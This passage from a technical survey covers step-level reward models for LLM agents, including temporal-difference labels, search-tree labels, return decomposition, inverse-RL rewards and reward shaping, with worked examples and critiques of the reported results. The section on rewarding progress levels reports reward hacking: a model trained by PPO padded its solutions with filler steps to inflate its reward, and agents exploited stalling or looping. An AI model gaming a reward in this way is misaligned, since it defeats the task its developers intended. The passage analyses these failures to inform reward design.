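### Temporal-difference targets

Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM avoids fresh continuations altogether. It samples 16 complete attempts per task and labels each step partly with the scores that the model itself gives to later steps. This is temporal-difference learning, in which a later prediction serves as a target for an earlier one. With M_t for the model's score of the action at step t, the change from one score to the next is

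δ_t = r_t + γ M_t − M_(t−1)

Generalised advantage estimation combines these changes into an advantage estimate Â_t as before, with λ = 0.95, and the target for the score is

Q̂_t = Â_t + M_(t−1)

For the last action, the target is the environment's final reward. (Taken literally, the formula for δ counts this reward twice at the last step, once as r_T and once in M_T, so the calculation below keeps only r_T.)

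Without discounting, the target simplifies to

Q̂_t = (1 − λ)( M_t + λ M_(t+1) + … + λ^(T−t−1) M_(T−1) ) + λ^(T−t) r_T

so each target is a weighted average of the model's own scores and the actual outcome. Take a successful attempt with four actions, where the model currently scores the first three at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The target for the second action is 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.6) + 0.95² × 1, or 0.956. In a failed attempt with the same scores it would be 0.054.

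Xi and colleagues limit WebShop episodes to six turns, so the outcome has a weight of at least 0.95⁵, or 0.77, in every target. Each target therefore depends mostly on whether the attempt succeeded. In a twenty-turn episode, the outcome's weight for the first action falls to 0.38, and the model's scores matter more. Relying more on these scores reduces the noise from a single outcome, but the scores are poor early in training.

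### What the progress loss adds

The model learns from two losses. The first covers promise, the chance of success, and compares each score with its target:

L_Q = E[ ½ (M_t − Q̂_t)² ]

The second covers progress, the advantage, and compares the change between successive scores with the change between their targets:

L_A = E[ ( (M_t − M_(t−1)) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_(t−1)) )² ]

The total is L_Q + β L_A, with β = 1.

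The step from advantage to a difference in scores relies on deterministic transitions. The advantage is Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t). If an action always leads to the same next state, and there is no reward before the end and no discounting, then the value of that next state equals the value of the action that led there:

V(s_t) = Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

and the advantage becomes Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1)).

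Even in a deterministic game, the agent can't know what it will observe next. Suppose a drawer contains the potato half the time, and the agent's chance of success is 0.9 if it finds the potato there and 0.3 if it doesn't. Opening the drawer then has an action value of 0.6. If the agent always picks up the potato when it finds it, the advantage of picking it up is zero, but the difference in scores is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the drawer is empty, an equally routine next action gets −0.3. Scoring actions by this difference therefore credits or blames them for what the previous observation revealed.

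This does less harm than it could, because the model still outputs a single score for each action. If e_t is the error M_t − Q̂_t, then L_Q is ½e_t² and the progress loss L_A is (e_t − e_(t−1))². Both are zero when the scores match their targets, so L_A keeps the same target scores as L_Q but changes which errors are penalised more. L_A adds nothing if the model overrates two neighbouring steps by 0.1 each, but it adds 0.04 if the model overrates one and underrates the other by 0.1. Equal errors on two candidate actions don't change their ranking, which may be why the extra loss helps in search. Xi and colleagues found that performance dropped without this loss.

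### Results in WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft

Xi and colleagues tested their model in WebShop and two other environments. In BabyAI the agent moves around a grid, opens doors and carries objects, and in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items from their ingredients. The main test is beam search. With a setting of 8×8, the agent keeps eight partial attempts, tries eight actions from each, and keeps the eight results with the highest scores. These are the results with Qwen2.5-3B, as success rates except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards:

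| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation of expert attempts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| further training on own successes, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| 8×8 search with an ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| 8×8 search with a process value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| 8×8 search with Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The process value model gives every step the final reward of its attempt. On WebShop, its labels can't differ much from AgentPRM's because the outcome weighs so heavily there, yet AgentPRM leads by 21.5 points. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the lead in the same test is 5 points (62.5 against 57.5). The value model did worse with the larger agent than with the smaller one, which suggests that something went wrong in the larger agent's run and that the 21.5-point lead is larger than the usual benefit. On BabyAI, the two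 models score nearly the same.

Xi and colleagues also trained a PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels. It scored 70.5 on WebShop with 8×8 search and 88.3 on BabyAI, and took 1.9 and 2.8 times as many sampled tokens, respectively, as the temporal-difference version. Both ratios are below the upper estimates of 2.5 and 9.5 for these turn limits, presumably because many attempts end early.

The comparison favours the temporal-difference method on compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how the value is estimated. The Monte Carlo version labelled a step 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded, which barely distinguishes a risky step from a safe one. Averaging the outcomes of those continuations would have fixed this without extra rollouts. The Monte Carlo version also started from one attempt per task, compared with 16 for the temporal-difference version, so its labels covered fewer situations.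 The 5.5-point gap on WebShop is also small for a test of 100 tasks, since each result has a standard error of about 4 points.

### Labels from search trees

A search tree is a middle option between running only complete attempts and sampling new continuations from every point in an attempt. It starts at the task description and branches where the agent tries different actions from the same history, so later attempts reuse the beginnings of earlier ones.

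Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, build such trees for WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. To save rollouts, they branch only in roughly the first three to five steps and stop expanding a branch once it has ended with zero reward. They then work backwards from the final rewards:

Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ max Q(s_(t+1), a_(t+1))

where the maximum is over the actions that the tree contains. One lucky branch is enough to raise every label before it, much as one lucky continuation decides a hard label. If ten branches each open a different cabinet and one finds the potato, the step before the split gets the value of the successful branch, as though the agent would know which cabinet to choose. The maximum makes more sense if the agent will also search when it is deployed, because it can then try several branches and keep the best.

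Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, use averages instead. Each of 40 iterations walks down the tree and at every node picks the child s_j with the highest

V(s_j) + c √( log N(parent) / (1 + N(s_j)) )

where N counts visits and c is 0.5. The second term favours children that the search has rarely visited. At the end of this path, the agent samples up to five different actions and completes one attempt from each. The outcomes then update the average of every node above. A node with a value of 0.5 after four visits that gains three new children with outcomes 1, 0 and 1 moves to (0.5 × 4 + 2)/7, or 0.57. Because the search keeps returning to promising branches, these averages will tend to be higher than the policy's ordinary success rate. Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits and train a reward model on the rest by squared error.

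A single policy, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, generated the trees in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. When this policy makes five attempts at a task and the reward model picks one, the success rate on ALFWorld rises from 71.6% to 94.8%, and the WebShop score rises from 61.4 to 71.0.

The same reward model also helps agents whose attempts it never trained on. Across nine tasks, using it to choose the best of five attempts raised LLaMA-3-70B's average score from 62.4 to 74.9. AgentGen, a weaker agent, improved from 38.6 to 44.4, though its score on ScienceWorld fell by 3.3 points.

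These gains are plausible even though the labels measure one policy's chance of success. Choosing among five finished attempts mostly requires recognising success, and whether a finished attempt succeeded doesn't depend on which policy produced it. Scores should differ between policies for unfinished attempts, but best-of-five selection hardly tests those scores.

In a more demanding test, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on 70,000 WebShop actions from two Llama 2 agents, then used it to score individual steps for Llama 3 8B. That agent scored 70.6 with the learned step rewards, 66.2 without step rewards and 72.0 with labels from direct rollouts. For Llama 2 7B, whose actions were in the training data, the corresponding scores were 68.9, 67.4 and 71.3. The learned rewards thus transferred to another policy, though they helped both agents less than direct rollouts did.

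### When the policy never succeeds

Researchers working on mathematics treat the labels' dependence on the policy as an error. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels learns only the chance that the model completing the solutions will reach the answer. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the correctness of a step shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They use a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting that step, and count those as failures.

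For an agent, the same correction would often be a mistake. If a shopper opens the wrong product, presses "back" and buys the right one, the wrong click still left a good chance of success, and a label for Q should reflect that. Q depends on the policy by definition, but this becomes a problem when the policy is weak. For example, an agent that never learned to use the microwave fails the hot-potato task whether it finds the potato or wanders between cabinets. Both get the label 0, so the PRM learns nothing about which is better.

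Rare successes are nearly as bad as none for estimating the chance of success. If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, 16 continuations have an 85% chance of containing no successes. If one action doubles the chance of success from 1% to 2%, it would take about 1,200 continuations of each action for the difference to reach two standard errors. Xia and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on ALFWorld was weaker than those trained on their other two environments, and suggest this may be because ALFWorld signals only success and gives no partial credit.

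All of these methods therefore begin with a policy that sometimes succeeds. Choudhury's agent solved 64.9% of the test games before its first round. Xiong and colleagues' agent had imitated GPT-4, and the agent that built Xia and colleagues' trees had imitated expert attempts, including 830 from ALFWorld. Expert trajectories also help because an agent that always fails from the start may still succeed when it takes over with the hot potato already in hand. Rollouts from such late steps give those steps non-zero labels, while earlier steps stay at zero until the agent improves. Interpolated labels don't have this gap, because t/T is positive from the expert's first step regardless of the agent's ability.

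## Inferring step rewards from whole trajectories

A developer can train a step scorer using only facts about whole trajectories, such as how each attempt ended or which agent produced it, without first giving each step a number to predict, as interpolation, recipes and rollouts do. In SPA-RL, Wang and colleagues train a model to score each step of an attempt so that the scores add up to the final reward. InversePRM, a second method from Choudhury's paper, learns to tell an expert's steps from the learner's and uses no final reward. Progress advantage compares the probabilities that two versions of a language model give to the same action, and trains no scorer.

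### Step scores that add up to the outcome

Wang and colleagues first fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on expert trajectories. The resulting agent attempts every training task ten times, which makes 28,510 attempts on their 2,851 ALFWorld tasks. A second model of the same size, with a small output network on top, then reads the history and the action at each step and outputs a contribution ĉ_t, which can be negative. Training minimises the average over all attempts of

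( ĉ_1 + ĉ_2 + … + ĉ_N − R )²

where N is the number of steps and R is the final reward. Nothing in this loss refers to an individual step.

During reinforcement learning with PPO, the agent no longer receives the final reward. Each step instead earns

r_t = ĉ_t + 0.5 g_t

where g_t is 1 if the environment could execute the command and 0 if it could not. ALFWorld's standard reply to failed commands makes g_t easy to compute.

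The first part of this reward comes from return decomposition, which *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced for reinforcement learning in general. A recurrent network is trained to predict an episode's final return after every step. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step, so if the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the agent heats the potato, heating earns 0.2. Adding this to PPO raised final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long reward delays.

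Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward around within an episode leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that each episode's total stays the same and there is no discounting. They also derive the best split, which gives step t an average reward of

Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

With this split, any change in the agent's expected return is rewarded immediately, so the expected future reward is always zero. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM uses the same difference to measure progress.

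### Many splits fit equally well

The loss in SPA-RL constrains only the sum of the step rewards. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo et al., 2021) starts from the same loss and calls the problem ill-posed, because there are far fewer outcomes than steps.

Suppose an agent always takes the potato first. It then either heats the potato or goes to the toaster, and finally either puts the potato on the table or looks around. All four combinations are equally common, and only heating the potato and putting it on the table succeeds. Here are three ways to score the steps:

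| Attempt | Outcome | All at the end | Even for the success | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take, heat, put on table | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| take, heat, look | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.25, 0.25, −0.50 |
| take, toaster, put on table | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.25, −0.25, 0 |
| take, toaster, look | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.25, −0.25, 0 |

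Apart from rounding, all three splits reproduce every outcome exactly, so each has a loss of zero. The first is the sparse reward itself. The last is the best split according to *RUDDER*, with the initial 0.25 chance of success credited to the first step. Much stranger splits also fit, such as scores of 5, −9 and 5 for the successful attempt.

More attempts would not narrow the choice of step scores, since the table already contains every attempt this agent can make. Varied data narrows the choice only if the model has to score an action similarly in different histories. But if the score depended on the command alone, no set of scores would fit, because success here depends on a combination of steps, which a sum of separate contributions can't represent. The first and third attempts would require heating to be worth 1 more than going to the toaster, while the second and fourth would require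 the two to be worth the same. The best fit gives the successful attempt a total of 0.75 and the last attempt −0.25.

A language model that reads the full history can fit the outcomes, but it tends to give similar scores to similar histories. How it learns to divide credit for an outcome among the steps therefore depends on this tendency, its initial weights and how varied the attempts are.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn of a bias they call explaining away. A state late in an episode often contains enough information to predict the outcome, so a model can ignore the earlier actions that caused it. They reduce this risk by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. The model in SPA-RL reads the whole history at every step, so it could learn to assign all the credit to the end of the episode.

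Ren and colleagues deliberately introduce a bias towards even splits. They pick K steps of an attempt at random and train the model to predict the outcome from those alone:

( R − (N/K) × sum of the K scores )²

On average, this equals the original loss plus a penalty on differences between the scores within an attempt. The penalty grows as K shrinks. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the method as a bridge between fitting the return directly and spreading it uniformly.

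With K = 1 and attempts of equal length, the best score for a step is the average outcome of all attempts that contain it, divided by N. Apart from the division, this is the pooled success rate that Choudhury's AgentPRM uses as a label. In the potato example, the steps of the successful attempt would score 0.08, 0.17 and 0.33. These scores rank heating above going to the toaster, but they add up to only 0.58.

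### What the proof in SPA-RL covers

Wang and colleagues prove that their step scores leave the policy gradient unchanged. (The policy gradient is the average direction in which training adjusts the policy.) They write each score as the change in some function Φ of the history,

ĉ_t = Φ(e_t) − Φ(e_(t−1)), with Φ(e_0) = 0

where e_t is the history after step t. In the return from step t on, all the intermediate terms cancel:

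ĉ_t + ĉ_(t+1) + … + ĉ_n = Φ(e_n) − Φ(e_(t−1))

The last term is already fixed when the agent chooses its action at step t, so it shifts the return of every available action by the same amount and contributes nothing to the gradient on average. The remaining term, Φ(e_n), is the total of all the scores. If the model is perfectly trained, this total equals the expected outcome, and the gradient is the same as with a single reward at the end.

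Any step scores can be written this way, because their running total is a function of the history. The proof therefore covers all three splits in the table and gives no reason to prefer one. It also limits what the method can achieve, because if the average gradient is the same, the step scores can help only by making estimates of it less noisy, which is already the purpose of PPO's critic.

The proof assumes no discounting, although the training objective in SPA-RL includes a discount. Suppose a failed attempt receives a reward of 0.6 at its first step and −0.6 at its tenth. Without discounting, the return is 0. With γ = 0.95, the second reward shrinks to −0.38 and the return is 0.22.

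It also leaves out the reward for executable actions, and that reward can change which policy is best. Without discounting, a success in eight turns earns 5, with 1 for the task and 4 for the commands. Twenty turns of executable but pointless commands earn 10. In WebShop, the environment lists the available actions and the agents' commands are practically always executable, so the agent effectively gets a fixed reward for every additional turn. The single epoch of reinforcement learning may have been too short for the agent to exploit this.

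Errors in the learned scores can change the objective too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add a correction at the end of each episode, equal to the true return minus the sum of the step rewards, so that the total always matches the true return. SPA-RL has no such correction, so if its model's step scores for a failed attempt sum to 0.4, the agent receives a total reward of 0.4 for that attempt.

### How much SPA-RL gained

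Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the reward separately on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks:

| Training | Success | Tasks solved | Executable commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert trajectories only | 73.1% | 98 | 89.9% |
| PPO with the final reward | 73.9% | 99 | 90.4% |
| PPO with progress scores | 77.6% | 104 | 91.1% |
| PPO with the reward for executable actions | 77.6% | 104 | 94.2% |
| PPO with both (SPA-RL) | 79.1% | 106 | 93.7% |

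SPA-RL solved seven more tasks than ordinary PPO, but only two more than PPO with the reward for executable actions. Each result has a standard error of about five tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence that the progress scores help once the agent is already rewarded for executable actions.

Removing ĉ_t from the reward formula would leave no term that depends on success. If the run in the fourth row did this, its agent reached 77.6% without any information about whether it had completed its training tasks. It seems more likely that the run kept the final reward, in which case a simple check on commands did as well as the learned decomposition.

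On WebShop, SPA-RL succeeded in 64.1% of tasks, 1.1 percentage points more than RAGEN, which estimates advantages for both turns and tokens. On VirtualHome, a household simulator with longer tasks, SPA-RL succeeded in 53.4%, 1.3 points more than RAGEN. The differences are about two of 200 tasks on WebShop and three of 247 on VirtualHome.

Wang and colleagues also report that SPA-RL's advantage over PPO on ALFWorld generally grows with the length of the task. SPA-RL did worse than PPO on tasks of up to four steps, but completed 25% more tasks than PPO in the range of 25 to 29 steps. Since the two methods differ by only seven tasks overall, that 25% could mean five completed tasks instead of four.

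SPA-RL's comparison with Choudhury's AgentPRM is misleading. SPA-RL lists AgentPRM's success rate as 73.9%, but this figure and all six success rates by task type match Choudhury's results after the first of three rounds. The final agent reached 88.1%. The two methods also started from different agents: SPA-RL went from 98 solved tasks to 106, while AgentPRM went from 87 to 99 in its first round.

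Later PPO baselines are much stronger. In *AttnSR* (2026), PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model reaches 91.2% on ALFWorld, and dividing credit among the steps raises this to 97.1%. The method divides credit using the policy's own attention weights instead of a fitted sum, and it needs no separate reward model. It traces the weights backwards to estimate how relevant each earlier step was to the final response. The final result, compared with a running average, determines whether the selected steps receive a reward or a penalty.

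### Telling the expert's steps from the learner's

InversePRM is for developers who have expert trajectories and an environment to practise in, but no reward signal. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the learner. Instead of learning a reward first and estimating Q from it, Choudhury learns Q directly, using the identity

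r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next history and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. The reward for one step is thus the part of Q that the next step's Q does not account for. Writing d for the difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) with a sampled a′, the model minimises

L = −E_expert[ log σ(d) ] − E_learner[ log(1 − σ(d)) ]

so that d is high on the expert's steps and low on the learner's. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which must be a mistake, since minimising it would raise d on the learner's steps too.)

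With equal amounts of data from both, an unrestricted classifier would learn

d = log( frequency of the step in the expert's data / frequency in the learner's data )

A step that the expert takes three times as often as the learner would have a reward of ln 3, or about 1.10. A step that both take equally often would have a reward of 0, even if it is essential to the task. Its Q can still be high, because Q also includes the rewards for later steps.

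This reward measures resemblance to the expert, so if the expert habitually visits the toaster, visiting it earns a reward. The model could also learn differences in how the two agents write their reasoning, even if these don't affect the task.

The expert in Choudhury's test was an 8-billion-parameter agent that Choudhury and Sodhi had trained on GPT-4o's corrections. It acted from the text alone, so its demonstrations included searching. InversePRM used 10,000 of these demonstrations, along with up to 10,000 attempts by the learner from all rounds so far. After fitting Q, it trained the policy the same way as AgentPRM.

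| Agent | Success on ALFWorld | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned on the 10,000 demonstrations | 63.4% | 85 |
| starting policy for both methods | 64.9% | 87 |
| AgentPRM, round 1 | 73.9% | 99 |
| AgentPRM, round 2 | 85.8% | 115 |
| InversePRM, round 1 | 82.8% | 111 |
| InversePRM, round 2 | 86.6% | 116 |
| expert | 91.0% | 122 |

InversePRM solved 31 more tasks than ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, far more than chance would explain. Choudhury argues that InversePRM did better because its learner practises in the environment and can correct its own mistakes, while an agent that only imitates an expert struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path.

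InversePRM's lead over AgentPRM was twelve tasks after one round but only one task after two. Demonstrations gave the learner a faster start, since it did not have to discover good strategies by trial and error, but there is little sign that they led to a better final agent. InversePRM also used fewer attempts than AgentPRM, whose results come from 70,000 rollouts. That comparison leaves out the training of the expert, and the expert also supplied much of the information that an outcome reward would have provided.

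Progress was uneven across task types. Of the 17 two-object tasks, the learner solved 6 before training, 6 after the first round and 11 after the second, while the expert solved 16.

### Comparing a trained model with its base

The classifier in InversePRM has to estimate how much more often one agent takes a step than another. For two language models, a developer can read such a ratio from their output probabilities. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, do this with a model trained by reinforcement learning, π*, and a reference model from before that training, π_ref. Their score for a token a after the text s is

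log π*(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)

which is positive if training made the token more likely. They call this progress advantage, because in theory it is proportional to an advantage.

The derivation starts from a common training objective, which maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from the reference. At each point in the text, the best policy maximises

Σ_a π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ]

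where β sets the strength of the penalty. Subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, the solution is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

and Z(s) is the number that makes them do so. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

Substituting this back into the objective shows that its maximum, the value V(s), is β log Z(s). The right-hand side is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage.

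For example, suppose each action is a single token, the reference model heats the potato or visits the toaster with equal probability, the action values are 1 for heating and 0 for the toaster, and β is 0.5. The trained model then heats the potato with probability 0.88, and the scores multiplied by β are 0.28 for heating and −0.72 for the toaster. They differ by exactly 1, as the action values do.

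Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but this works only when the model's output fully determines the next state. In an agent's environment, the reward formula also needs the expected value after the next observation, which can't be computed from the two models' probabilities. The advantage formula doesn't need this extra term because Q already averages over possible observations.

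V in this formula includes the penalty, so the trained policy's average advantage is positive (0.16 in the potato example) instead of zero. Summing token scores therefore tends to favour long outputs, which is one reason to average them instead.

### When the ratio is an advantage

The result is exact only if π* is the true optimum of the penalised objective, π_ref is the reference used in that training, and there is no discounting. Released models rarely come with enough information to check these conditions. Most developers publish only a base model and a final one, and several stages of training may separate the two. If so, the ratio also reflects changes in style and formatting.

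The derivation gives the advantage under whatever reward the developer used in training, which may have had nothing to do with shopping or airline bookings. The score is therefore useful on a new task only if the model learned something general about completing tasks.

Many training algorithms have no explicit penalty and instead clip the ratio between new and old probabilities. Oh and colleagues argue that the derivation also covers these algorithms, because a policy whose ratio to the reference stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε has a KL divergence of at most about ε²/2. But a policy can stay close to the reference without having the exponential form that the derivation requires. In addition, PPO clips the ratio to the policy before the latest update, so over many updates the ratio to the original reference can move well outside these limits.

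In a controlled test, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and on FrozenLake, a grid game where moves sometimes go wrong at random. They used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 new levels. With the true reference, the method picked a successful attempt for every Sokoban level. With an earlier base model as the reference, it beat random selection by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, the two references gave similar gains over random selection, but both results were far from the best possible.

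### Results on five benchmarks

The main experiments use public pairs of models. In the first experiment, an agent attempts each task eight times, and the score is used to select one attempt. The benchmarks are WebShop, BFCL (multi-turn use of software tools), AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. ThinkPRM-14B is a process reward model trained on mathematical reasoning.

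| Benchmark and agent | Average attempt | Single attempt without random sampling | ThinkPRM-14B | Progress advantage | Any of the eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Gemma 4 4B | 41.6 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5 9B | 26.4 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| BFCL, Gemma 4 4B | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCL, Qwen3.5 9B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
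| AgentDojo, Gemma 4 4B | 38.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.5 9B | 89.0 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline, Gemma 4 4B | 34.5 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| τ²-bench Airline, Qwen3.5 9B | 64.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Progress advantage beat the average attempt in every row, including by 15.6 points for Qwen3.5 on WebShop. But on BFCL and AgentDojo, it did no better than a single attempt without random sampling, which uses an eighth of the compute.

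These figures are also somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues report the best of 25 combinations of rules for each setting. The rules, such as taking the mean, the minimum or the last value, combine token scores into step scores and step scores into a score for the attempt. With one fixed combination, which they chose using the same test results, the method's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, though it still ranked first among eight methods.

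In a separate WebShop test, Oh and colleagues compared progress advantage with Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, which they retrained on 8,000 shopping attempts. Each method chose among eight attempts by Qwen2.5 7B on each of 100 tasks. AgentPRM succeeded on 33 tasks and progress advantage on 35, while the average attempt succeeded 31% of the time. The gap is two tasks, although Oh and colleagues describe AgentPRM as far behind. They then trained the agent on WebShop with GRPO and used the model from before this training as the reference, which is closer to the conditions of the derivation. With this change, progress advantage succeeded on 38 tasks.

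The method also predicts whether a finished attempt succeeded. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On the airline tasks, progress advantage scored between 0.72 and 0.87 for four agents and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to act as a judge, for three of them. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, it scored between 0.66 and 0.72, and the judge beat it for three of the four agents. There are only 50 airline tasks, and for one agent, which solved six of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

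These tests all score whole attempts. Only the fifth benchmark, Who&When, tests the scores of individual steps. It contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, each marked with the step where the decisive error occurred. The method predicts that the error is at the step with the lowest score. On the attempts by a hand-designed team of agents, it came close to AgenTracer, a model trained to find such errors. The task remained difficult for every method. A low score is also indirect evidence of an error, because it shows only that training made the action less likely, for whatever reason.

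## Using progress scores in training and search

Step scores are harder to use in training than in choosing actions, because the developer has to turn them into rewards. The obvious method, rewarding the agent with its current score at every step, can give it more total reward for never finishing the task than for finishing it.

### Paying for the level or for the change

Suppose a progress model gives a score of 0.5 to an agent that has brought the potato to the microwave. If the agent receives the current score as a reward at every step, it gets a total of 10 by standing there for 20 steps. It gets only 4.5 by finishing the task directly, which is 3.5 from the six scores along the way (1/6, 2/6 and so on) plus a success reward of 1.

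Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen in mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, rewarding it with the PRM's score for each step plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution the PRM scored these filler steps at only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many steps that the total return reached 146. The model was less accurate than one trained with only the reward for correct answers.

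Rewarding the change in score removes the incentive to stand still. If Φ(s) is the score of state s, moving from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is zero when the state doesn't change. The rewards for an episode add up to the final score minus the initial one, which can't exceed 1 when scores lie between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues tried a reward based on the difference between neighbouring scores, and another that capped each step's reward at zero so that extra steps could never add to the total. Both made training stable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead has the grader subtract 0.3 when a solution repeats itself, but this works only if the grader detects the repetition.

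A progress reward has to penalize lost progress as well as reward gains. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of -1, and a move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and back then gives a total reward of 1. If the move back also subtracts the bonus, the total is -2, the same as without any bonus.

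### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the same discount that applies to the agent's returns. A progress score can serve as Φ.

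The proof is a matter of adding up. From step t onwards, the discounted extra rewards are

γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) + γ[ γΦ(s_(t+2)) − Φ(s_(t+1)) ] + …

Each state's potential appears with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when it leaves, both times with the same discount. Everything cancels except the two ends. If the episode ends in state s_N, the shaped return is

G′_t = G_t − Φ(s_t) + γ^(N−t) Φ(s_N)

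The agent is already in s_t when it chooses its action, so −Φ(s_t) is the same for every choice. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the last term vanishes and

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping therefore doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Klassen notes that this identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment.

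Here is the hot-potato episode with Φ set to the share of the expert's steps completed, γ = 0.95 and a potential of zero at the end:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward | With the success reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 3 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| take potato 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| go to microwave 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| heat potato 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
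| go to diningtable 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| move potato 1 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.833 | 0.167 |

The discounted sum of the added rewards is exactly zero, whether or not the agent succeeds, because a negative reward at the end cancels the earlier ones. The added rewards help by giving the agent feedback sooner.

How much that helps depends on the potential. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which has the same effect as the best split in *RUDDER*. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a fixed potential makes the same updates as one that starts with that potential added to its Q-values. A progress model used this way is a first guess at the value function. A bad guess slows learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues had already tried such a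 guess with an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential rose with the number of flags collected.

### The discount and the end of the episode

The theorem fails if the developer gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward but discounts the returns. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn is realistic, since *VETTA* uses it for both ALFWorld and WebShop. An agent that moves from a state scored 1/3 to one scored 1/2 receives a reward of 1/6. Moving back on the next turn gives a reward of −1/6, which is discounted to −0.95/6. The round trip therefore gives a net reward of 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

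Rewriting the plain difference shows where the profit comes from:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The second part again rewards the level of progress, but at 5% of full strength. Repeating the round trip forever earns only about 0.085 in total, so an agent would prefer the loop only if it expected less than that from everything else it could do. This may be true of a weak agent early in training.

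Leaving a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can do far more harm. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of zero and no discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the ending with no reward.

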